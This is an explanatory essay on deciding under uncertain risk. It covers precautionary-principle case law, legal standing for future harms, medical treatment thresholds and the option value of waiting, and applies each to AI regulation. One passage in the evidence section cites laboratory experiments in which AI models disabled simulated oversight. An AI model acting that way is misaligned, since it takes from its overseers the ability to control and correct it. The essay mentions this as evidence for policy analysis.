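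*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on how much evidence the precautionary principle requires. Farmers added Pfizer's antibiotic virginiamycin to feed because it made animals grow faster. In 1998 national ministers in the Council of the European Union banned this use, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people. They worried that related antibiotics, which hospitals might need for dangerous infections, would then stop working. Scientists had not proved that this would happen, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health.

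The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban. It ruled that public authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The data available when the authorities act must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it.

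The judges also separated the scientists' task of assessing the risk as thoroughly as circumstances allow from the politicians' task of deciding how much risk the public should bear. Politicians may reject their advisers' conclusion, as the Council did here, but they must explain why and rely on evidence of at least comparable scientific quality. The judgment requires more than conjecture but less than proof. That range is wide, and without a numerical threshold like Stevens's one in a thousand, two governments could apply the judgment correctly to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

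The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle has a deeper defect. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that its strong versions forbid any step with a possible serious risk, and so forbid every option, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator who delays a new drug for more trials protects patients from side effects, but some patients may die without the drug. Sunstein suggests that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

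Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that this happens only if the principle has no fixed standard of evidence and harm. Anyone applying it should first state how bad a harm must be and how well the evidence must support it. Steel also requires precautions to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also advise against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

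Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. A carbon tax that slows economic growth a little causes a real loss, but it has no comparable route to catastrophe. The rule therefore supports the tax without also prohibiting it. The drug example is harder because patients may die whether the drug is released or delayed. Steel's test might rule out a long delay and still allow a limited release with close monitoring.

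Steel's reply refutes the claim that precaution always contradicts itself, but it doesn't guarantee an answer in every case, because sometimes every available option could plausibly lead to disaster. For example, some people fear that a national ban on frontier AI research would give a hostile state a decisive military advantage. If their evidence is as good as the evidence for the original danger, the ban fails the consistency test, but compulsory safety testing may still pass. Sunstein does support a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, provided that governments also consider the costs and dangers of acting.

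### Asking a court to stop a risk

A regulator can act on its own initiative, but a private person suing in a US federal court must have *standing*, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Three Supreme Court decisions involve claimants whose injury lay partly or wholly in the future.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the US government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They spoke regularly to people whom the government might target, and some had begun to travel to meet contacts in person instead of telephoning. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing to sue because their injury was not "certainly impending". The injury depended on a chain of five events, which began with the government deciding to target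 their contacts and ended with it intercepting one of their own conversations. Even if each of five independent events is 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. The claimants' travel costs did not give them standing either, because they had spent the money out of fear of an injury that was too uncertain to count.

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), unlike in *Clapper*, the Supreme Court allowed the plaintiff to sue, and it did so unanimously. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticise politicians who had voted for President Obama's health-care law, but Ohio made some false campaign statements a crime. A congressman had already filed a complaint about similar criticism, and a state panel had found probable cause to believe that the group had broken the law. The justices said that a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough. That sounds more generous than *Clapper*,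 but the group also had a stronger forecast of harm, because Ohio had already acted against it once and handled between 20 and 80 such complaints a year.

The third case shows that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, but that the risk alone does not entitle them to damages. The credit-reporting company TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. It sent reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, while the alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in its files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held by five to four that those 6,332 people could not claim damages for the false alerts.

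The difference arises because an injunction can prevent an injury, while damages repair a loss. Justice Kavanaugh imagined a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. A court could reasonably have ordered the reckless driver off the road, but once she is home, she has no loss to claim for, like the pleural plaques claimants in England. The justices left room for damages where the exposure itself causes a separate loss, such as emotional injury to someone who knows about the risk.

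Even people who sue to prevent harm often fail, because a general risk to the public does not make their own injury imminent. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* describes how unions and health groups sought stricter federal limits on asbestos. Although asbestos causes cancer, the judges held that general claims about increased exposure were not enough to establish standing. Someone who sued an AI developer over a possible worldwide disaster would face the same difficulty, and their claim would also depend on a chain of uncertain events at least as long as the one in *Clapper*.

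### Restrictions that have already begun

In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated a future injury as a present one on different grounds. Young people and others had challenged a climate law that required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not adequately set out the cuts required after that.

The judges did not find that the law breached the state's duty to protect life and health from climate change, because legislators have wide discretion over how to do that. They focused on freedom, and reasoned in four steps:

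1. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the climate and eventually to reach climate neutrality.
2. Only a limited amount of carbon dioxide can still enter the atmosphere if warming is to stay within the agreed limits.
3. Emissions before 2030 use up part of that amount irreversibly.
4. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so the more the law allows now, the more severely the state will have to restrict people's freedom later.

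Expert advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, consistent with a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C. On that estimate, the law would have left less than one billion tonnes after 2030. The judges accepted that the figure was uncertain, but held that legislators must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible damage. They concluded that the law's effect on the claimants' freedom already resembled an interference, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the reductions after 2030. Within months, parliament amended the law to require a 65% cut in emissions by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045.

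This goes further than a deeming rule. The carbon budget was already being used up, even though the restrictions on freedom lay in the future. The argument is harder to apply to AI, where no one has identified a fixed budget that each new model uses up, but it fits irreversible decisions better. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can reliably recall every copy. If the model later proves dangerous, a government may have only harsher measures left.

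### Probability, severity and evidence

| Test | Probability required | Severity required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol, 1976 | No fixed figure; a graver harm needs a lower probability | Danger to public health or welfare | Reasoned judgement on incomplete science |
| Benzene, 1980 | A significant risk: one in a thousand may qualify, one in a billion does not | Material damage to workers' health | Substantial evidence, but not scientific certainty |
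| Virginiamycin, 2002 | More than a hypothetical risk | A level of risk that politicians consider unacceptable | A thorough scientific assessment, but not proof |
| Injunction from a US federal court | Harm that is certainly impending, or a substantial risk of it | A concrete injury to the claimant, which need not be grave | Specific facts about the claimant's own situation |
| German climate law, 2021 | Later restrictions that present emissions make practically unavoidable | Serious restrictions on freedom | Uncertain estimates with a sufficiently reliable basis |

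Regulators give a lot of weight to how severe a harm would be when they decide whether to act, but American judges give it very little when they decide whether someone may sue. A likely minor fine next month can give a claimant standing, while a small chance of a million deaths may not. People who fear an AI catastrophe would therefore usually do better to persuade a regulator or legislature than to sue.

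Severity can make up for a low probability, but none of these tests lets it replace evidence. The laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight would probably show that loss of control is more than purely hypothetical. It is less clear that they would support a finding of significant risk, because nobody can calculate odds like Stevens's from them. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify, and that it can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. A regulator under pressure to produce a single probability for loss of control might disguise a policy decision in this way. EPA's approach to lead is a better model. It published the studies on both sides, explained the judgement it had made where they did not settle the question, and reduced the lead in stages.

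## When do doctors treat a condition for what it may become?

Judge Wright held in the leaded gasoline case that a small chance of grave harm can justify action, but he gave no way to calculate how small. In the 1970s, two Boston physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, developed a way to calculate how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. The same calculation applies to a healthy person who may fall ill later, and it helps explain why doctors treat some progressive conditions early and leave others alone.

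### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of developing a disease, and her doctor must decide now whether to treat her. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who would otherwise fall ill, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who would have stayed well, including side effects and inconvenience. *Decision curve analysis revisited* applies the reasoning to a prognosis of this kind:

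1. A proportion *p* of such patients would fall ill without treatment. Treating them adds *p* × *B* to the average benefit per patient.
2. The others, a proportion 1 − *p*, would have stayed well. Treating them adds (1 − *p*) × *H* to the average harm per patient.
3. Treatment is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*.
4. Rearranging this gives the treatment threshold: treat if *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*).

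If *H* is 1 and *B* is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among 100 patients with a 5% risk, treatment helps five people by 19 units each and harms 95 by one unit each, so the total benefit equals the total harm. A doctor who uses this threshold is therefore making a value judgement. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, she considers an untreated disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

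A riskier treatment raises the threshold. If *B* stays at 19, the threshold is 4/23, or about 17%, when *H* rises to 4, and 50% when *H* rises to 19. A less effective treatment also raises the threshold. If *H* is 1 and *B* is only 4, it is 20%. A doctor needs to think the disease at least as likely as not only when *H* is at least as large as *B*, which is why Lord Rodger could say that doctors often prescribe at lower risks.

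*H* and *B* are hard to derive from a clinical trial. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give a version of the threshold model that uses figures trials do report. They recommend it when the event the treatment is meant to prevent also defines the disease, because the original model can then count that event twice. In their version, a doctor should treat if the patient's risk without treatment exceeds the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the proportion of cases it prevents.

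They apply this to people who have had a blood clot and could take drugs that prevent another one but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose a drug prevents half of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. The threshold is then 2% divided by 0.5, or 4%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 8%. Two patients with the same prognosis can therefore reasonably make different choices.

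A doctor can also order a test before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer calculated two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, she should treat without testing. Between them, she should test, because the chance that the result will improve her decision justifies the test's risks.

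A test that identifies people at higher risk can make treatment worthwhile in a population whose average risk is too low to justify treating everyone. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 people will fall ill, and that treatment gives each of them 19 units of benefit (*B*) but does 1 unit of harm (*H*) to anyone who would have stayed well. Treating everyone produces 570 units of benefit and 970 of harm. If a test picks out 100 people, of whom 20 will fall ill, treating only those 100 produces 380 units of benefit and 80 of harm. The test is therefore worth using, even though it misses ten people who will fall ill and 80 of the 100 it selects would have stayed well.

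### Preventing diabetes

Doctors diagnose diabetes when a patient's blood sugar passes a certain level. People whose blood sugar is raised but below that level have *prediabetes*. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, American researchers randomly assigned 3,234 people with prediabetes to an intensive programme of diet and exercise, the drug metformin or a placebo. The diet and exercise group aimed to lose 7% of their weight and be active for at least 150 minutes a week.

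Knowler and colleagues reported in *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes with Lifestyle Intervention or Metformin* (2002) that diabetes developed each year in about 11 of every 100 people on the placebo, 8 on metformin and 5 in the diet and exercise group. About seven people had to follow the diet and exercise programme for three years to prevent one case. In terms of the formula, the participants' risk was high, and exercise did little harm to those who would not have developed diabetes anyway.

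The difference between the groups was smaller after 15 years, when 55% of the original diet and exercise group had diabetes, compared with 62% of the placebo group. The researchers had offered everyone a version of the programme after the trial, which probably narrowed the gap. The groups did not differ significantly in overall rates of damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Early treatment clearly delayed diagnosis, but how much later damage it prevented is less clear. *B* may therefore be smaller than the first results suggested.

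### Small aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery. It usually causes no symptoms, but it tends to grow and often kills the patient if it bursts. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* cites studies of patients who were unfit for planned surgery. Doctors offered an emergency operation to only 32% of those whose aneurysms burst, and 58% of the patients they operated on died. Repairing the artery while the bulge is small could prevent a rupture, but patients can also die from the operation.

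Two trials compared early surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms with *surveillance*, meaning regular scans and an operation only if the aneurysm grew to a set size or caused symptoms. *The – Not – So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* reports that one of them, the UK Small Aneurysm Trial, recruited 1,090 patients from 1991 onwards, with aneurysms between 4.0 and 5.5 cm. Nearly 6% of the early surgery group died within 30 days of the operation. After an average of 4.6 years, early surgery had not reduced deaths.

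A longer follow-up showed a modest survival benefit for early surgery, but Zepf notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that the researchers suspected this was because more patients in that group had stopped smoking. The benefit was gone after 12 years, according to *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability After Endovascular*.

Surgery was safer in the American trial, known as ADAM, but the conclusion was the same. *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2002) reports on 569 patients assigned to immediate surgery and 567 assigned to surveillance. Only 2.7% of the immediate surgery group died from the operation. After an average of 4.9 years, the group's death rate from all causes was still 21% higher than the surveillance group's, although this difference could have been due to chance. Eleven patients under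 surveillance had a rupture, and seven of them died.

Nearly 62% of the surveillance group in ADAM eventually had the aneurysm repaired, so the prognosis that their condition would worsen was right for many of them. But operating earlier did not help them live longer. *B* is the benefit of treating now compared with the best alternative, and here the alternative was a later operation that usually came in time. Patients whose aneurysms never reached the trigger, or who died of something else first, avoided surgery.

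Surgeons later developed endovascular repair, which lines the artery through small incisions and has a lower death rate than open surgery. A lower *H* should favour earlier treatment. NEJM Clinician describes an American trial that compared this method with surveillance in 728 patients with aneurysms of 4 to 5 cm. After an average of 20 months, two people in each group had suffered a rupture or died because of their aneurysm. With so few events, the trial could not rule out a small benefit, but there was little to gain in the short term. A review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research, found an early survival advantage for surveillance. It covered four trials of open or endovascular repair, with 3,314 participants in all.

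### A fixed size for surgery

Surveillance falls between treating a condition and ignoring it. As in an if-then commitment, the doctor accepts the prognosis but postpones the dangerous treatment until the patient's condition reaches a threshold set in advance.

*Final follow-up of the Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study (MASS) randomized trial* sets out one such arrangement, for British men aged 65 to 74:

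| Width of the artery | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Under 3.0 cm | No further scans |
| 3.0 to 4.4 cm | A scan every year |
| 4.5 to 5.4 cm | A scan every three months |
| 5.5 cm or more | Referral to a hospital to consider surgery |

Doctors also referred any man whose aneurysm had grown by 1 cm or more in a year or had caused symptoms. The intervals between scans suit the speed of the disease. A 4.4 cm aneurysm that grew by 1 cm in a year would measure only 5.4 cm at the next scan. A condition that could go from harmless to deadly within a month would need far more frequent tests, and surveillance might not work at all.

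The measurement must also predict the danger. Larger aneurysms burst more often. Among patients unfit for surgery, *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* gives yearly rupture rates of 3.5% at 5.5 to 6.0 cm and 6.3% above 7 cm. In ADAM, where the aneurysms under surveillance were smaller, the rate was 0.6%. There must also be enough time to treat the patient after the trigger is reached. A scan would be of little use if the patient were likely to die while waiting for surgery.

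The trials support the 5.5 cm threshold less firmly than its wide use suggests. They showed that waiting until 5.5 cm was at least as good as operating earlier, but they did not compare surgery at 5.5 cm with surgery at 6 cm. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* suggests that aneurysms just above 5.5 cm may also have a low risk of rupture. In the British trial, women died from ruptures more often than men, and current guidelines generally recommend considering surgery at 5.0 cm for women. A fixed threshold keeps doctors from having to debate each scan, but someone still has to revise it when the evidence changes.

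### Prostate cancer

Prostate cancer often grows slowly, and many men who have it die of something else. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate makes, can lead to a diagnosis years before any symptoms. In the ProtecT trial, British researchers offered this test to men aged 50 to 69 and found 2,664 with cancer that had not spread beyond the prostate. They randomly assigned 1,643 of them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. Men under monitoring had regular PSA tests, and a rise of at least 50% within a year led to a review of their treatment.

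Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported what had happened to the men after a median of 15 years:

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy at some point | 61.1% | 90.4% | 92.5% |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer were small enough to be due to chance. With only 45 such deaths, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from early treatment. But the cancer spread about twice as often under monitoring. For every 21 men assigned to surgery instead, roughly one fewer had cancer that spread.

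Surgery also did more harm. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan et al., 2023) reports that 18% to 24% of men in the surgery group needed pads for leaking urine in the later years of the trial, compared with 9% to 11% in the monitoring group, a difference of roughly one man in ten. Men with the same tumour may therefore choose differently between surgery and monitoring, depending on whether they fear metastases or incontinence more.

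ProtecT also showed how uncertain a prognosis can be. About half of the men whose cancer later spread had tumours that looked low-risk at the start. The disease was well studied and the researchers had ten years of data on these same patients, but they wrongly expected the larger number of metastases under monitoring to lead to more deaths by year 15.

### Alzheimer's disease before symptoms

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid begins to build up in the brain many years before memory fails. Scans and blood tests can detect it in people who feel well. If doctors could remove it at that stage, they might prevent damage that no later treatment can reverse. But many older people with amyloid never develop dementia, so doctors would also be treating people who did not need treatment.

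The largest completed trial of this idea, reported in *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* (Sperling et al., 2023), gave solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had amyloid in the brain but no cognitive impairment. After about four and a half years, the drug had not slowed cognitive decline. Newer drugs clear existing clumps of amyloid, which solanezumab does not, and have modestly slowed the disease in people with early symptoms.

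One of these drugs is Eli Lilly's donanemab. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is a trial of donanemab in people without symptoms. In September, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reported that the trial was still exploring whether early detection and treatment can delay the disease. In July, Eli Lilly's *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) announced that a blood test had performed about as well as a brain scan at confirming amyloid in people without cognitive impairment, but added that neither test is currently indicated for such people.

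Another Eli Lilly trial, of the drug remternetug, includes people with no symptoms. In Psychiatric Times' *Updates on Remternetug for Alzheimer Disease*, two executives at Lilly, which would sell the drug, argue that treatment works better in patients whose thinking is less impaired. That makes it plausible that treatment before symptoms would work better still, but does not prove it.

The strongest hint of a benefit comes from families with rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's at a fairly predictable age. Bateman and colleagues (2025) followed people with such mutations who had taken another amyloid-clearing drug, gantenerumab. Those who started without symptoms and took it longest (about eight years on average) seemed to have roughly half the usual risk of developing symptoms. But the group was small, and the difference could have been due to chance. Even if the benefit was real, the treatment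 might do less for people at much lower risk.

The harms of treatment are better known than the benefits. In a trial of donanemab in people with early symptoms, scans showed brain swelling in about a quarter of those who took the drug. The swelling usually caused no symptoms, but researchers linked three deaths to the treatment. For a healthy person with amyloid, doctors therefore know something about *p* and *H* but do not yet have a reliable figure for *B*. Better blood tests will improve estimates of *p* but will not provide that figure.

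### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a real abnormality that would never have caused the patient any trouble. For example, a test correctly finds cancer cells, but the cancer would have stayed harmless for the rest of the patient's life. Nobody can recognise overdiagnosis in an individual patient, because once doctors have removed a tumour, they cannot see what it would have done.

Researchers can sometimes detect overdiagnosis in a whole population, as Ahn, Kim and Welch did in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014). In 1999 South Korea began a national screening programme for several common cancers. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as a cheap extra. By 2011, doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate. They found more than 40,000 cases that year, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year.

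Autopsies suggest that about a third of adults have a small thyroid cancer, usually without knowing it. Almost all the South Korean patients had part or all of the thyroid removed, and most then needed hormone tablets for life. About 11% of patients who had surgery developed a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

In 2014 a group of doctors publicly discouraged the scans, and the number of thyroid cancer operations fell by about a third within a year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that thyroid cancer had really become more common and that early surgery had kept deaths down, because a real epidemic would not have ended so abruptly.

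Overdiagnosis can make a screening programme look successful. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 of them survive. If screening then finds another 900 people with harmless cancers, 950 out of 1,000 patients survive, and the survival rate rises from 50% to 95% even though the same 50 people still die. Patients may also be grateful for an operation they did not need, because each of them seems to have survived cancer.

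Doctors can also monitor some very small thyroid cancers instead of operating at once, as Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, has done since 1993. In a study of 1,235 patients monitored there, about 8% of tumours had grown by 3 mm or more after ten years, and no patient had died of thyroid cancer.

### When to look for a disease, and when to name a predisease

The South Korean clinics had ignored advice that was more than 40 years old. In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by Wilson, a British medical officer, and Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. They proposed ten conditions for screening people without symptoms:

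1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a recognisable early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The public finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors adequately understand how the disease develops, including the change from its hidden stage to obvious illness.
8. Doctors have an agreed policy on whom to treat.
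9. The cost is reasonable in relation to medical spending as a whole.
10. Screening continues over time and is not a single campaign.

Thyroid scans in South Korea met several of these conditions. The test was cheap and acceptable, and surgeons knew how to remove a tumour. But doctors could not tell which small cancers would become dangerous, and they treated nearly everyone. Aneurysm screening does much better on both points, because the risk of rupture rises with size and doctors have a fixed policy on when to consider surgery. *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* (Oliver-Williams, Sweeting and colleagues, 2019) reports that screening reduces deaths from aneurysms by up to half. Most men with a positive result have an aneurysm too small for surgery, so the benefit depends on being able to leave those men untreated safely.

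The criteria, like the European judgment on virginiamycin, set no numerical thresholds. They are most useful for identifying what a programme lacks. For example, a programme with an excellent test still fails if doctors do not know what to do with the result.

Doctors sometimes give a raised risk its own name, such as prediabetes. The name can lead people to change their habits, but it can also turn healthy people into patients. In *Predisease* (2011), Anthony Viera proposed three criteria for such labels. People with the label must be far more likely to develop the disease than people without it, an available treatment must reduce that likelihood, and the benefits of treating the predisease must outweigh the harms across the whole population.

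The participants in the Diabetes Prevention Program easily met the first two criteria. It is less clear that everyone with prediabetes does. In 2003 the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting blood sugar level at which prediabetes begins, which added many people at lower risk than those in the trial. More than a third of American adults now qualify. A treatment that is worthwhile at the trial's risk of 11% a year may not be for someone whose risk is 1%, even though both people have prediabetes. Amyloid without symptoms does not yet meet the second criterion, because no trial has clearly shown that treatment prevents dementia.

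### Earlier patients and a comparison with waiting

All of these decisions depend on records of many earlier patients. Doctors could set a sensible interval between aneurysm scans because they had seen how fast thousands of aneurysms grew and how often they burst. The records must also include untreated patients. Once South Korean surgeons were removing almost every small thyroid cancer they found, they could learn very little from their own patients about which cancers were harmless.

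Patient records alone cannot show that early treatment works. In 1966 the surgeon Emerick Szilagyi reported that 49% of patients with aneurysms over 6 cm survived for five years after surgery, compared with 17% of those under observation. But surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for the operation, which could explain some of the difference. Doctors had equally good reasons to expect that repairing small aneurysms would save lives, and they learned otherwise only by randomly assigning patients to early surgery or surveillance.

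Such a trial exposes some patients to the worse choice, which is acceptable when nobody knows which choice that is and the researchers can stop if one group does badly. Governments can sometimes test a protective measure this way, for instance by introducing it in some hospitals before others. They cannot run such a test for a danger that would strike every country at once, and so far they have no record of earlier cases for frontier AI. For the gravest forecasts, they would have to estimate *p*, *H* and *B* without either kind of evidence that made the medical thresholds credible.

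## Is it better to act now or to wait and learn more?

Doctors could safely leave small aneurysms alone because they learned something from each scan and could usually still operate later. Economists have studied when waiting is worthwhile for these reasons and have put a value on it. Their results are relevant to whether a government should restrict AI before it knows how dangerous AI is. They support whichever choice is easier to correct later, which is not always to wait.

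### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), considers a choice between preserving land and developing it. A government can develop preserved land later but cannot restore developed land. It does not yet know how much the land will be worth in its natural state, but it will find out with time. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

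Suppose that, in later years, development will turn out to be either 10 better than preservation or 6 worse, with equal probability. A government that commits itself to development now can expect an average gain of 2 in those years. If it waits to find out, it can develop only in the good case, so it expects half of 10, or 5. The difference of 3 is the *option value*, the expected gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. In general, if *D* is the later value of developing, *P* is the later value of preserving and E means the expected value:

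Option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The option value is never negative, because a government that learns something can still do what it would have done anyway. In the example, developing this year makes sense only if this year's benefit is more than 3, but an adviser who overlooked the chance to learn would recommend developing now for any benefit above zero.

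Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one item a year, which sells for 200. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of about 773 in today's money, even though the firm loses a year of sales.

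Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has an option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A government that will know no more next year gains no option value by postponing its decision until then.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

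If a technology may do damage that nobody can repair, the government has a reason to regulate early, just as Arrow and Fisher would have it protect the land. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, so the government also has a reason to wait, as the firm does before it builds the factory. In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD likewise says that both benefits and policy costs may be irreversible.

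Regulation can also be politically hard to undo. Companies that have paid for a licence may want to keep the licensing system because it deters new competitors. The economist Charles Sims reports that political inflexibility and unrecoverable costs together often affect environmental policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. A similar result is much harder to believe when the irreversible damage is human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct anything.

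Governments sometimes reverse large regulations, as EPA did with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, but manufacturers cannot recover what they already spent on compliance. How much is lost depends on the measure. If a government requires safety tests and later drops the requirement, developers lose some money and time. If it bans a line of research for ten years, the researchers may move to other work, and patients may die for lack of a treatment the research would have produced.

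### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge made the argument known as *Collingridge's dilemma*: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet predict its social consequences. By the time they discover the harmful ones, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and society that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

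*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that control over a technology weakens because people and institutions adapt to it and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct regulation. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models such as ChatGPT once they have started, even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

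The evidence dilemma is mainly about not knowing enough in time. Collingridge adds that a government may become less able to act while it learns. A government that waits five years may know which rule it needs but be unable to pass it. He therefore favors decisions that are easy to correct.

The dilemma describes a tendency and has exceptions. For example, the EPA managed to reduce the lead in petrol after fifty years of use, although people had been breathing in lead during that time.

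### A worked example

Whether to act now or wait depends heavily on the chance of a timely warning. Suppose a harm of 100 has a probability of 0.2, and a protective measure that costs 8 would remove 90% of the harm. The government can take the measure now or wait for a clear warning. Let *s* be the chance that, if the danger is real, the warning comes early enough for the measure to work.

1. If the government never acts, its expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20.
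2. If it acts now, it pays 8 and still has a 0.2 chance of losing 10. Its expected loss is 8 + 2, or 10.
3. If it waits and the danger is unreal, it loses nothing.
4. If it waits and the danger is real, it loses 18 when the warning comes in time (8 for the measure and 10 in remaining harm) and 100 when it does not.
5. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.2 × [18*s* + 100(1 − *s*)], which equals 20 − 16.4*s*.

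Waiting is better only if 20 − 16.4*s* is less than 10, which requires *s* to be more than about 0.61.

This assumes that the government can never recover the cost of the measure. Suppose instead that it gets half the cost back if the danger turns out not to be real. That saves 4 with a probability of 0.8, so the expected loss from acting now falls to 6.8, and waiting is better only if *s* is more than about 0.80.

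| Chance of a warning in time | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice if the cost is unrecoverable | Better choice if half is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.9 | Act now | Act now |
| 0.50 | 11.8 | Act now | Act now |
| 0.70 | 8.5 | Wait | Act now |
| 0.90 | 5.2 | Wait | Wait |

A graver harm makes waiting harder to justify. If the harm is 1,000 and everything else stays the same, *s* has to be more than 0.96 for waiting to be the better choice. Waiting becomes easier to justify if the harm is less likely. With a harm of 100 and a probability of 5%, acting now has an expected loss of 8.5 and never acting has one of only 5. The government should then wait even if it expects no warning, because the probability is below the treatment threshold of about 9% for this measure.

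The example favors waiting in two ways. It assumes warnings are never false. If the government also receives a warning in a quarter of the cases where the danger isn't real, waiting costs another 1.6 on average, and *s* has to be more than about 0.71 for waiting to be better. It also assumes the measure works as well late as early. If a late measure removes only half the harm, acting now is better even when a warning is certain.

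A warning is useful only if the danger produces a visible sign before it does serious damage, someone is looking for that sign, ministers believe the warning, and the measure takes effect in time. If each condition has a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, *s* is about 0.66 and waiting is slightly better in the original example. At 85% each, *s* is about 0.52 and acting now is better.

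### Lead time

Lead time matters more when a technology changes quickly. If a capability doubles every four months and a law takes 18 months to pass and apply, the capability grows about 23-fold (2^4.5) in that time. If it doubled once a year, it would grow less than threefold.

A 23-fold increase in capability need not cause 23 times as much harm, because criminals still need a motive and access to a target, and defenders can use the same systems to find weaknesses first. Harm might grow much more slowly than capability, or stay near zero until systems reach a certain level and then rise suddenly. Legislators can use the figure of 23 to judge how out of date their evidence could be when the law takes effect, but not to predict how dangerous the systems will be.

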